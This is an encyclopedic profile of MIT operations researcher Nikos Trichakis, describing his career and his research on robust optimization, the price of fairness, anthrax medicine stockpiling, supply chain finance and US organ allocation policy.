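# Nikos Trichakis: career, research on fair allocation, and role in computing ethics at MIT

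## Training, academic posts, collaborators and awards

Nikolaos (Nikos) Trichakis is an operations researcher at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He studies how to divide scarce resources, such as donor organs, efficiently and fairly, and how to plan when important numbers are uncertain. He is also associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), an initiative of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing.

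Operations research is the use of mathematical models, above all optimization, to make decisions about resources and processes. An analyst writes down the choices open to an organization (how much to order, which patient gets the next kidney), the limits on those choices (a budget, a number of beds) and a quantity to maximize or minimize, such as profit or deaths. An algorithm then searches for the best choice within the limits. Trichakis has worked on how to decide what should count as "best" and how to handle numbers that nobody knows yet, problems that come before the search and are often harder.

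### Education and posts

Trichakis has a bachelor's degree from Aristotle University in Thessaloniki and master's degrees from Stanford University and Imperial College London, all in electrical and computer engineering, according to his official biography, MIT Sloan's *Nikos Trichakis*. Before his doctorate, he also worked in quantitative finance at SunGard APT in London. He found his field, operations research, at Stanford, where he saw that it lay between engineering and mathematics, as he recalled in a 2021 MIT News profile, *Rewriting the operating manual*. The course list on his own page, *Nikolaos K. Trichakis*, shows that he was a teaching assistant in electromagnetics at Stanford in autumn 2006 and was assisting in a course for managers at MIT by spring 2008.

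Trichakis received his doctorate from MIT's Operations Research Center in 2011. Dimitris Bertsimas and Vivek Farias advised his thesis, *Fairness in operations*, which combines a theory of fair allocation with a method for ranking kidney patients.

From 2011 to 2016 he was on the faculty of Harvard Business School, where he taught technology and operations management and later a course on operations for investors. He moved to MIT Sloan in 2016 and received tenure in 2020. As an associate professor, he held the Zenon Zannetos (1955) Career Development Professorship, according to UT Southwestern's *Nikolaos Trichakis*, a profile for a medical education course. He then became J.C. Penney Associate Professor of Management, the title given in the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Nikos Trichakis*. He was a full professor and J.C. Penney Professor by November 2024, according to a copy of his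 MIT Sloan page archived that month.

### Collaborators

His publication list divides fairly cleanly by subject, and each subject has its regular co-authors:

- Stephen Boyd worked with him at Stanford on communication networks. Their conference papers of 2007 and 2008 deal with network utility maximization: how to share a network's capacity among its users so that the sum of their utilities (numbers for how much each user gains) is as large as possible. One pool and many claimants is also the form of his later fairness problems.
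- Bertsimas and Farias are his co-authors on fairness. The three published two papers of theory, in 2011 and 2012, and in 2013 *Fairness, Efficiency and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*.
- Dan Iancu has written with him on robust optimization, on fairness between investment portfolios, and on firms in debt.
- Gerry Tsoukalas of the Wharton School and Jiri Chod of Boston College are his main partners on finance and supply chains.
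- Bertsimas and Theodore Papalexopoulos are the constant names on his more recent transplant work, including *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* and *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*.

The groups overlap. Iancu and Tsoukalas, for instance, joined him on *Is Operating Flexibility Harmful Under Debt?*, a paper about firms that can change their inventory plans at will. A firm with heavy debts may use this flexibility to sell off stock and then lose value because its business has shrunk. According to MIT News, the three concluded that indebted firms need the most discipline over their inventories.

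### Plans that tie in the worst case

Robust optimization is a way to choose a plan without assigning probabilities to unknown numbers, such as next year's returns, the demand for a product or the length of a delay. The planner specifies the range of values these numbers might take, called the "uncertainty set", and picks the plan whose worst result over that set is best. In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis (2013) asked what happens when several plans tie for the best worst result.

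Suppose a firm faces either a recession or a boom. Plans A and B both earn $10 million in a recession, but in a boom Plan A earns $15 million and Plan B earns $30 million. Classical robust optimization compares only the worst results, so it rates the plans as equal, and a computer may well return Plan A even though Plan B is never worse and earns twice as much in a boom.

Iancu and Trichakis therefore added a condition. A plan is "Pareto robustly optimal" if it has the best possible worst case and no other feasible plan does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Plan B qualifies and Plan A does not. Iancu gives the test for this in his lecture slides, *Introduction to Robust Optimization* (2024). Start from a plan x that is already optimal in the worst case. Consider every change y that keeps the plan feasible and loses nothing in any scenario u, and find the change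 with the largest gain in one scenario p from the interior of the uncertainty set U:

maximize p·y, subject to y·u ≥ 0 for every u in U, and x + y feasible.

If the largest gain is zero, x cannot be improved on. If it is positive, x + y is a better plan and is itself Pareto robustly optimal. The scenario p has to come from the interior because a change that never loses, and gains somewhere, must show a gain there. At the edge it might not. In a pure recession, for example, A and B give the same result. Halfway between recession and boom, moving from A to B gains $7.5 million, so the test detects the improvement.

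This check is no harder to compute than the original problem, so the improvement takes little extra computation. The algorithm used to solve the original problem also matters. When only some of the tied plans are Pareto robustly optimal, none of those lies in the interior of the tied set, where the common "interior-point" algorithms tend to stop. Iancu therefore prefers the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, for robust problems.

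The two researchers tested the idea on thousands of instances of three problems: choosing a portfolio, stocking retailers from one warehouse, and speeding up a project whose tasks may run late. They found that it could perform significantly better than classical robust solutions. However, it only breaks ties between plans that do equally well in the worst case, so a Plan C with $9 million in a recession and $60 million in a boom would still lose to B. In 2023 Trichakis, Bertsimas and two Dutch co-authors extended the idea to problems in which the planner decides in stages and learns new information between them.

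### Stockpiling medicine against a bioattack

Planning in stages is also central to *Designing Response Supply Chain Against Bioattacks*, in which Simchi-Levi, Trichakis and Zhang (2016) examined where the United States should store medicines against a deliberate release of anthrax, and how much to store in each place. Central depots are cheap to run and can serve any city, but their supplies take 12 to 36 hours to arrive. Local stores, or medical kits in people's homes, are faster but cost more.

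In the model, the government decides where to store medicine, an attacker strikes, and the government then ships what it has. The attacker can learn where the medicine is and target the cities with the least of it, so the government's choices affect where demand will arise. Planning for the worst case is easier to defend here than in most business problems because the attacker is trying to cause it.

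The last move is difficult because a complete plan needs a shipping decision for every possible attack, and there are infinitely many. The team restricted itself to simple rules in which each shipment is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the surge in demand at each location. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve at very large scale. They proved that these rules are optimal if survival chances are uniform across the network and each depot serves only its own administrative area. In tests on small networks without these conditions, the rules were on average 0.01% worse than the optimum and always less than 1% worse.

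For the American case, they used a survival curve from earlier medical research, in which a person treated t hours after infection survives with probability e^(−(0.004t)²), for t up to 200. They considered simultaneous attacks in any two states, with up to two cities hit in each and detection within 48 hours. A target of 90% survival required an inventory budget of about $77 million a year, and a target of 95% required roughly $330 million.

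The curve partly explains the jump. Achieving 95% survival requires treating people within about 57 hours of infection, and 90% requires treating them within about 81. If detection takes the full 48 hours, the 95% target leaves about 9 hours to get medicine to people, which is too short for a central depot, while the 90% target leaves about 33. This rough calculation assumes everyone receives the drug at the same moment, but it shows why the last few percentage points require moving stock from the depots into the cities.

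The dollar amounts come from the 2016 working version. Simchi-Levi, Trichakis and Zhang published the final version in 2019. Its model also covers the capacity to hand out the medicine, and its case study uses a network with millions of nodes. The paper won the 2020 Koopman Prize of INFORMS, the Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences, the main professional society in the field.

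### Proving a firm's quality to a lender

A small firm often pays high interest because the bank cannot tell whether the firm is good. Chod, Trichakis and colleagues (2018) compared two ways for a good firm to show its quality in *On the Financing Benefits of Supply Chain Transparency and Blockchain Adoption*. The firm can ask for a larger loan, which any bank sees, or buy more inventory, which a bank normally cannot check.

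Their model has a strong firm and a weak one. The strong firm is less likely to fail and has a larger market if it succeeds, so it would naturally borrow more. A large loan request therefore suggests strength, which gives the weak firm a reason to imitate it. To set itself apart, the strong firm must borrow so much that imitation is no longer profitable. The weak firm can easily imitate a large cash loan because it can leave the excess in the bank. It can't recover money spent on perishable or custom-made stock, so it gives up sooner, and the strong firm can prove itself while ordering closer to the amount it would have preferred.

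How much this helps depends on the strong firm's own probability of failure:

- If it is very low, the weak firm gains so much from passing as strong that no loan request can separate the two. Only verified stock can.
- In a middle range both signals work, and stock is the cheaper one.
- Above that range the weak firm has little reason to pretend, and the two signals cost the same.

The advantage also disappears if the firm can resell its stock for what it paid. The theorem is about verified stock, and any sufficiently cheap way for banks to check purchases would work. Chod and colleagues use blockchain only as a running example in that part of the paper.

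They argue for blockchain (a shared digital record that is extremely hard to alter) on grounds of cost. Trichakis already knew the alternative, warehouse receipts, from *Credem: Banking on Cheese*, a Harvard teaching case he wrote with Tsoukalas in 2015. The paper cites it on how expensive the receipts are and how exposed they are to fraud. The team built an open-source system, b_verify, with the MIT Media Lab's Digital Currency Initiative. A server collects many transactions, condenses them into a short cryptographic fingerprint and writes only the fingerprint to the Bitcoin ledger. A single Bitcoin transaction has at times cost $20 to $40, but spreading the fee over many records reduces it to a fraction of a cent per record.

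In the team's example, a farmer delivers grain to a warehouse. The farmer, a warehouse employee and an internet-connected scale each sign the entry, and the system records it only if all three agree. A bank can then confirm that the receipt is genuine and that the farmer has not already pledged it for another loan.

Data entry is the weak point, because a ledger protects false data just as well as true data. Three signatures make a false entry harder, but people who collude and tamper with the scale could still get one through. The model predicts better loan terms, but the team did not measure them among borrowers.

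### Awards

Trichakis's first prizes for research have all been for work outside fairness and transplantation. His thesis and transplant papers have taken second and third places or been named finalists. The table is based on Trichakis's own list, with first prizes at the top. M&SOM is the Manufacturing and Service Operations Management Society, part of INFORMS.

| Year | Prize | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
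| 2013 | INFORMS Junior Faculty Interest Group paper competition | First | *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* |
| 2018 | INFORMS Optimization Society young researchers prize | First | *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* |
| 2018 | M&SOM best paper award, finance and operations | First | *Is Operating Flexibility Harmful Under Debt?* |
| 2020 | INFORMS Koopman Prize | Winner | *Designing Response Supply Chain Against Bioattacks* |
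| 2021 | M&SOM best paper award, finance and operations | First | Blockchain and supply chain transparency paper |
| 2023 | INFORMS Pierskalla Award | Second | *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* |
| 2012 | INFORMS George B. Dantzig Dissertation Award | Third | Doctoral thesis |
| 2011 | INFORMS Pierskalla Award | Finalist | Kidney allocation paper with Bertsimas and Farias |
| 2022 | INFORMS Daniel H. Wagner Prize | Finalist | *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* |

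The INFORMS award pages *Nikolaos K. Trichakis* and *Dimitris J. Bertsimas* confirm the dissertation award, the 2021 prize and the 2023 second place. MIT Sloan also lists a 2021 digital teaching award.

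## The price of fairness: measuring what a fair allocation costs

When bad weather cuts the capacity of American airports, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide which flights wait. Delays cost US passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. Researchers have built models that find the schedule with the lowest total cost of delay, but most have gone unused. In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis attribute this to fairness. The schedule with the lowest total cost can leave some airlines worse off than the current one does, which gives them good reason to oppose it.

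A fairer schedule would be easier to adopt but would usually save less. The three researchers worked out how much less for a broad class of problems that also includes sharing bandwidth in a network.

### Efficient and fair allocations

Suppose a decision maker divides scarce resources among n parties. Each feasible division produces a list of n utilities, one for each party. The "utility set", U, contains all of these lists. Runway capacities, budgets and preferences affect the problem only by determining which lists are in U, so one theorem can cover both airlines and data networks.

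For example, four people might share one unit of a resource. The first two need half a unit for each unit of utility, the last two need a whole unit, and nobody's utility can exceed 1. U then contains every list of utilities with ½u₁ + ½u₂ + u₃ + u₄ ≤ 1 and each u between 0 and 1.

The efficient (or "utilitarian") allocation maximizes the sum of utilities. Here it gives the whole resource to the first two people, so the utilities are (1, 1, 0, 0) and their sum is 2.

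Proportional fairness looks at percentage changes instead. An allocation f is proportionally fair if, for every other list u in U,

(u₁ − f₁)/f₁ + … + (uₙ − fₙ)/fₙ ≤ 0.

If U is convex (a condition explained below), this is the allocation that maximizes log u₁ + … + log uₙ. In the example it is (½, ½, ¼, ¼). Moving from there to the efficient allocation would double the utility of two people and reduce that of the other two to zero. These percentage changes add up to zero, so there is no net percentage gain to justify the move.

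Max-min fairness raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the example everyone gets ⅓.

The price of fairness is the share of the greatest possible total that the fair allocation gives up:

price of fairness = (greatest total utility − total under the fair allocation) / greatest total utility.

| Rule | Resource received | Utilities | Total | Price of fairness |
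|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ½, ½, ¼, ¼ | 1.5 | 25% |
| Max-min fairness | ⅙, ⅙, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.33 | 33% |

In this example, proportional fairness divides the resource equally, while max-min fairness equalizes the benefit each person receives. Max-min fairness reduces the total benefit more because two thirds of the resource must go to the people who benefit less from each unit.

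### Where the two rules come from

Both rules have their roots in bargaining theory, where economists list properties that a fair division between two parties ought to have and then look for a rule that has them. Bertsimas and colleagues use five such axioms:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible allocation is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: swapping the parties' names swaps their utilities and changes nothing else.
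- Affine invariance: the units and the zero point of each party's utility scale don't affect the choice.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the decision maker loses some options but keeps the chosen one, the choice stays the same.
- Monotonicity: if one party's best possible result stays the same, and the other party can now get at least as much as before at every level the first might demand, the other party must not end up with less.

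No rule satisfies all five. John Nash showed in 1950 that only one rule satisfies the first four, and proportional fairness extends it to any number of parties. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity also leaves only one rule. It gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With more than two parties, equal fractions can waste resources, because some people could gain without anyone else losing. Max-min fairness corrects this by maximizing the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on. It reflects the philosopher John Rawls's view that the worst-off should have priority.

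Anyone who accepts the first three axioms must therefore still choose between the last two, and the choice affects how much efficiency could be lost.

### The theorem and why it holds

The main theorem assumes that every party has the same greatest possible utility and that U is compact (bounded, with its edges included) and convex. For n parties, Bertsimas and colleagues proved that

price of proportional fairness ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

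price of max-min fairness ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Number of parties | Proportional fairness, at most | Max-min fairness, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |

With two parties, a fair allocation loses little of the possible total, whatever the details of the problem. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for a hundred parties, where proportional fairness might keep only 19% of the possible total and max-min fairness only 4%.

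The proof for proportional fairness turns any problem into a shopping problem. First rescale utilities so that the most anyone can get is 1. The percentage test above then rearranges to

u₁/(n·f₁) + … + uₙ/(n·fₙ) ≤ 1 for every u in U.

This works like a budget of 1, in which each unit of utility for party j uses 1/(n·fⱼ). No feasible allocation can exceed the budget, so the efficient total is at most the largest total utility that fits within it, with up to one unit per party. To reach that maximum, fill the parties with the largest fⱼ first, because their units use the least of the budget.

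If √n is a whole number, the gap between the shopper's total and the fair total is widest when √n cheap parties have a price of 1/√n and all the others have a price of 1. The efficient allocation serves the cheap parties fully, for a total of √n. Proportional fairness spends 1/n of the budget on each party, so the cheap ones get 1/√n, the others get 1/n, and the total is 2 − 1/√n. Dividing the second total by the first gives (2√n − 1)/n, the fraction of the efficient total that proportional fairness achieves. For n = 4, these are the prices in the worked example, so its 25% loss is the largest possible under proportional fairness with four people.

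The argument for max-min fairness is similar, but its budget line passes through the point where everyone has the same utility, and its worst case is different. Suppose the first two people in the example needed only a quarter of a unit for each unit of utility. The efficient total would be 2.5, while max-min fairness would give everyone a utility of 0.4, for a total of 1.6 and a price of 36%. Proportional fairness would give utilities of (1, 1, ¼, ¼), which also add up to 2.5, so its price would be zero.

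Bertsimas and colleagues found such cases in a simple communication network made of a single line of links. Short connections use one link each and long ones use every link, so a long connection takes capacity from all the short ones. In these networks, the max-min bound is exact for an odd number of parties, and a similar example shows that it is also exact for even numbers. The proportional bound is exact whenever √n is a whole number.

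Convexity means that if two allocations are possible, every mixture of them is possible too. The proof relies on convexity because it ensures that a straight budget line can touch the set at the fair point and keep the whole set on one side. Without convexity, the price of fairness can approach 100% even for two parties. Suppose the decision maker can either give everything to one person, who gets a utility of 1, or split it, which gives each person 0.01. Under max-min fairness, the decision maker chooses the split, and total utility falls by 98%, from 1 to 0.02. Tossing a coin to decide who gets everything would instead give each person an expected utility of ½, for an expected total of 1. Lotteries of this kind make any utility set convex, provided the parties accept a fair chance in place of a fair result.

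The other assumption, equal greatest utilities, is harder to ensure. A second theorem drops it, and the bounds usually get worse. For max-min fairness, the surviving share 4n/(n + 1)² is multiplied by the average of the parties' greatest utilities divided by the largest of them. With two parties, one of whom can gain four times as much as the other, the bound rises from 11% to 44%.

### One parameter between efficiency and equality

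A decision maker may want something between these rules. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, used a family of objectives that economists already knew, in which a single number α ≥ 0 expresses aversion to inequality. The decision maker maximizes

u₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1−α),

or the sum of logarithms if α = 1. Under this objective, a small gain to a party with utility u counts in proportion to u^(−α). If one party has half as much as another, its gains count equally at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. So α = 0 is the efficient rule, α = 1 is proportional fairness, and the result approaches max-min fairness as α grows without limit. In the four-person example, the price of fairness is 17% at α = 0.5 and 29% at α = 2.

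Under the same assumptions as before, the price of fairness is at most

1 − min over x in [1, n] of (x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x).

Setting α = 1 gives the earlier bound for proportional fairness, and letting α go to infinity gives the one for max-min fairness. As n grows, the guaranteed share of efficiency falls roughly as n^(−α/(α+1)), which is 1/√n for proportional fairness and 1/n for max-min fairness.

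The 2012 paper also measures the "price of efficiency", which is how far the lowest utility falls below the level that max-min fairness would guarantee. The bound on this loss falls as α rises, and with four parties it about equals the bound on the price of fairness at α = 2. Bertsimas and colleagues saw little reason to consider values of α outside the range from 0.5 to 2. Above 2, a manager could switch to max-min fairness and lose little more efficiency, and below 0.5, switching to the fully efficient rule would gain a lot of efficiency for a small further loss of fairness.

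They then returned to air traffic, with data on four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day. An airline's utility was the delay it would save compared with the FAA's existing rule, "ration by schedule", which gives out slots in the order of the original timetable. A minute of delay in the air counted as 1.5 minutes on the ground. On May 13, 2005, a day of severe weather, the four airlines had 46,821 minutes of delay between them. The model would have saved the following:

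| Rule | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total minutes saved | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient (α = 0) | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 802.5 | 862.5 | 862.5 | 1,492.5 | 4,020 | 5.0% |
| Proportional (α = 1) | 892.5 | 922.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 | 6.6% |
| α = 2 | 930 | 945 | 945 | 1,087.5 | 3,907.5 | 7.6% |
| Max-min | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 | 8.5% |

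Airline 1 had the second-largest delay of the four airlines, but the efficient schedule would have saved it no time. Proportional fairness would have saved it 892.5 minutes and reduced total savings across the four airlines by only 277.5 minutes. On July 27, 2006, the other day in the study, the efficient schedule would have saved no time for two of the four airlines, and max-min fairness would have reduced total savings by 5.6%.

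The price of fairness was higher when the team counted passengers' delay instead of flights'. On the 2005 day, the efficient schedule saved 575,700 passenger-minutes, while proportional fairness saved 445,000 and max-min fairness saved 397,800, which were 23% and 31% less. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so each minute of savings taken from their flights to help a smaller carrier affected more passengers.

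Bertsimas and colleagues argued for choosing α from worst-case bounds even when real data are available. The airlines would fight over which past days to use, since the selection would affect the result, while a worst-case bound would not favor any airline. This is a good argument for a regulator whose clients are in dispute, but the bounds can be too cautious. A manager willing to lose at most 20% of efficiency would have chosen an α of about 0.5 from the bounds, although even max-min fairness would have stayed well within that limit on flight delays. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from a simulation of two days with about a ninth of the country's daily domestic flights.

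### What the bounds leave open

The theory assumes that the decision maker knows everyone's utilities. If an airline could gain by exaggerating its losses, the problem is different, and economists study it separately.

It also assumes that utilities are comparable, because the price of fairness depends on adding them up. Proportional fairness does not need this assumption. If the first person's utility counted double, the rule would still give each of the four people a quarter of the resource, but the total utilities would change, and so would the price of fairness. Normalizing everyone's maximum utility to 1 avoids this problem when utilities only express preferences, but it is harder to defend when they measure something real, such as minutes of delay or years of life.

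The formulas also cannot settle which rule is right. With four parties, max-min fairness may reduce the total benefit by up to 36%, and whether equal benefit justifies that loss is a moral judgment.

Some of the bounds were also looser than necessary. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) gives the exact worst-case loss of efficiency under proportional fairness for any number of parties. For two parties it is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, compared with the earlier bound of 8.6%. This loss occurs when one party needs about 0.73 units of the resource for each unit of utility and the other needs one unit. Total utility is then 1.27 under the efficient allocation and 1.18 under the proportionally fair one.

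The slack comes from the shopping problem. When √n is not a whole number, the shopper runs out of money partway through one party, and the 2011 proof in effect treats that party as both cheap and expensive. This can't happen with four or nine parties, so the bounds for those cases don't change. Compared with nearby values of n, the correction is largest when n is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, such as six, where the bound drops from 35.0% to 33.3%.

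The improvement matters more when the parties' greatest utilities differ. For that case, Cao, Ding and Granot gave exact bounds for both rules, often well below the 2011 ones, and showed that the price of fairness is highest when one party can gain a great deal and all the others very little. They had submitted the paper to *Operations Research* by June 2025, and it does not appear to have come out in a journal yet.

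### A parallel discovery

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis submitted their paper in July 2009. In the same year, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues at the University of Patras presented a first version of *The efficiency of fair division*, which also uses the term "price of fairness". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Landscape for the Price of Envy-Freeness*, credit the two groups with introducing the measure independently.

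The Greek group started from conditions on an allocation, such as proportionality (each of n people gets at least 1/n of what the whole is worth to them), envy-freeness (nobody would prefer another's share) and equitability (all utilities are equal). They divided the greatest possible total utility by the greatest total that meets the condition. For two people and goods that can be cut into any pieces, their price of proportionality is 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072. This is a loss of 6.7%, exactly the figure that Cao, Ding and Granot later proved for proportional fairness. Their price of equitability for two people is 9/8, a loss of 11.1%, which matches the max-min bound.

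Caragiannis and colleagues showed that the price of envy-freeness for divisible goods lies between the order of √n and the order of n, but they could not narrow it further. Li and colleagues credit the 2011 paper with the answer, √n. The proportionally fair allocation of such goods is also envy-free, so the best envy-free allocation loses no more total utility than the theorem allows.

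## Organ allocation: from a method to national policy

When a donor kidney becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could use it, and hospitals receive offers in that order. A points system is one way to produce the ranking. Policymakers choose several criteria and give each one a weight w, and a patient's score is

w₁ × (criterion 1) + w₂ × (criterion 2) + …

Suppose a system gives one point for each year of waiting and half a point for each year of life the transplant would add. A patient who has waited six years and would gain four years of life scores 8 points. Another who has waited two years and would gain ten years scores 7, so the first patient gets the offer. If each added year of life earns a full point instead, the scores become 10 and 12, and the second patient gets the offer. Both versions use the same criteria, so most of the argument is about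 how to weight them.

### Finding the weights for kidneys

In his 2011 thesis, Trichakis proposed a method for calculating the weights from data, and he, Bertsimas and Farias published it in 2013. Policymakers first choose the criteria and the fairness constraints. For example, they might require that a certain share of kidneys go to patients over 50 or to patients with blood type O.

The researchers then take a past period, for which they know every patient and every kidney, and compute the assignment that would have added the most years of life:

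maximize the sum of c(p,k) · x(p,k) over all patients p and kidneys k.

Here c(p,k) is the number of life-years patient p would gain from kidney k, and x(p,k) is 1 if p receives k and 0 if not. Each kidney can go to only one patient, each patient can receive only one kidney, and the whole assignment must meet the fairness constraints.

Nobody could follow this assignment in practice, because it depends on knowing which kidneys will arrive later. It is useful because the calculation also shows how many life-years would be lost by tightening each constraint. If one more transplant for an older patient would mean losing three life-years elsewhere, the researchers add three life-years to the value of any kidney that goes to an older patient. Finally, they use regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data, to find the weights that bring patients' scores as close as possible to these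 adjusted values. The result is an ordinary points system with the criteria that the policymakers picked.

Trichakis tested the method against a points system that US policymakers had recently proposed. His version used the same form, criteria and fairness constraints, and produced an 8% larger gain in life-years. Relaxing some of the constraints raised the gain by as much as 30%, which gives a rough measure of the life-years given up for fairness in this setting.

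These are simulated gains over a proposal that never became policy. Trichakis used the policymakers' own data, statistical tools and simulator for every policy, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But if the estimates of how long patients live from those tools are wrong, his results have the same error.

Life-years are also a contentious goal. A young patient usually has more years to gain from a kidney than an old one, so a policy that only maximizes life-years will favor the young. Trichakis told MIT News that giving organs to the youngest recipients is "not going to be acceptable in practice", and his method addresses part of this problem through its constraints. Policymakers can guarantee older patients a share of the kidneys, but within each protected group the calculation still gives priority to whoever stands to gain the most years.

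### Livers

Trichakis, Bertsimas and several colleagues, among them the transplant surgeons Ryutaro Hirose and Parsia Vagefi, later published two papers on liver allocation. US policy ranked liver candidates mainly by MELD, a score that estimates from blood tests how soon a patient is likely to die. The first paper, published in 2019, used machine learning to predict more accurately who would die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. In simulation, ranking candidates by this prediction led to about 418 fewer deaths a year than ranking them by MELD.

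The 2020 paper dealt with the large differences in patients' chances of getting a liver across the country. Sending organs farther narrows these differences but makes transport harder. The team drew trade-off curves showing the fairest access achievable for each amount of transport. MIT News credits the paper with an estimate that a system weighing many factors at once would save 500 lives a year. This projection covers how the country shares livers as well as how doctors predict deaths, so it should not be added to the projection of 418.

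### Ethics-by-design

In 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the body that makes US allocation policy, decided to adopt "continuous distribution" for every organ. The older policies sort candidates into classes and rank them within each class. Continuous distribution gives each candidate one score built from several weighted factors. The idea came from the OPTN's committee on geography, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US allocation scores. The MIT group contributed a way to choose the weights.

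This problem was harder than the kidney one because there was no single quantity to maximize. In *Multi-Objective Optimization for Public Policy*, a thesis that Bertsimas and Trichakis advised, Papalexopoulos (2022) names three difficulties: the goals conflict, the people involved disagree about how to balance them, and many of those people have no training in analytics.

Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics-by-design*, proposed a framework that combines ethical theory, data and the views of the people affected. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen and two transplant analysts were among the authors. Their tool works as follows:

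1. A simulator runs the waiting list under many different sets of weights and records the results, such as deaths, travel distances and transplant rates for each group of patients.
2. A machine-learning model learns to predict these results directly from the weights, so that nobody has to run the slow simulator for each new idea.
3. An optimization algorithm searches for the best weights, given the limits that users set.

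A committee might, for instance, ask the tool to

minimize predicted deaths(w), subject to predicted travel(w) ≤ D and predicted gap between groups(w) ≤ G.

The committee chooses D and G. If it allows more travel, the algorithm finds new weights and calculates how many deaths they would prevent. Repeating this for many values of D traces the "efficient frontier", the set of policies that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Any policy off the frontier is wasteful, whichever goals someone values most. Choosing among the policies on the frontier is an ethical decision, which the committee makes rather than the algorithm.

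The machine-learning model predicts the simulator's output, which may differ from what would happen to patients. Even if the model predicts that output accurately, it will miss anything the simulator leaves out.

### The lung policy

Lungs were the first organ to move to the new policy. Before 2023, the first group consisted of candidates who had the same blood type as the donor and were within 250 miles of the donor hospital, as *Identical versus compatible blood typing* describes. A medical score ranked the patients within each group, so a very sick patient 251 miles away could rank behind a much healthier one at 249. On March 9, 2023, the new policy replaced these groups with a Composite Allocation Score.

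*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (2024), by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes the analytical framework behind their work on the policy. Three of the six authors came from MIT, and the others included analysts at the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the OPTN under a federal contract.

The researchers helped set only some of the weights, and policymakers made the final decisions on all of them. According to Valapour, the OPTN first used "revealed preference" exercises, which infer from people's choices how much each factor matters to them. These gave 15% of the score to candidate biology (how hard it is to find a compatible donor) and 20% to patient access, which covers children and people who have donated an organ. The lung committee wanted more analysis before it weighed medical urgency, survival after transplant and the efficiency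 of placing the organ. Modeling could help most with these factors, because few people have firm intuitions about how many deaths an extra five points for distance would cause. The researchers computed the likely results of different weights for policymakers to compare.

Patient access ended up with 25%. The table shows the policy's weights before and after a change in May 2026. They come from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN.

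| Factor | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list (one year) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after transplant (five years) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Candidate biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
| Patient access (children, prior living donors) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency (distance) | 10% | 15% |

### What happened after 2023

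In a release from MIT Sloan, Trichakis said he expected the new system to bring "gains across all fronts". It was projected to treat patients more equally across blood groups, heights, sexes, races, ages and regions.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the lung allocation policy, found signs of better access for short patients, women and some patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. Patients with the most antibodies, those with blood type O and those whose hospitals are cautious about accepting organs still had worse access.

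The type O problem results from the design of the new score. People with type O blood can normally receive only type O lungs, while type O lungs are compatible with everyone. The old policy offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type, so type O lungs tended to go to type O patients. Under the new score, patients of all blood types compete for them, and type O patients depend on the blood-type points, worth at most 5% of the score, to make up for having fewer possible donors.

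The OPTN adjusted the blood-type points in September 2023, about six months after the policy began, but this may not have been enough. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, wrote in a June 2026 comment to HRSA that type O candidates were still waiting longer than others. One comment is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the review.

Lungs also traveled further, and more of them were allocated out of sequence, meaning that someone other than the next person on the list received the offer or the organ. In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis found a correlation between the introduction of continuous distribution and a rise in this practice. The agency does not expect a change in the score to eliminate the problem.

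### A disputed correction

On November 20, 2025, the OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally. The board used an emergency procedure, and the change took effect on May 7, 2026, before the public had a chance to comment. HRSA expects shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance with the list.

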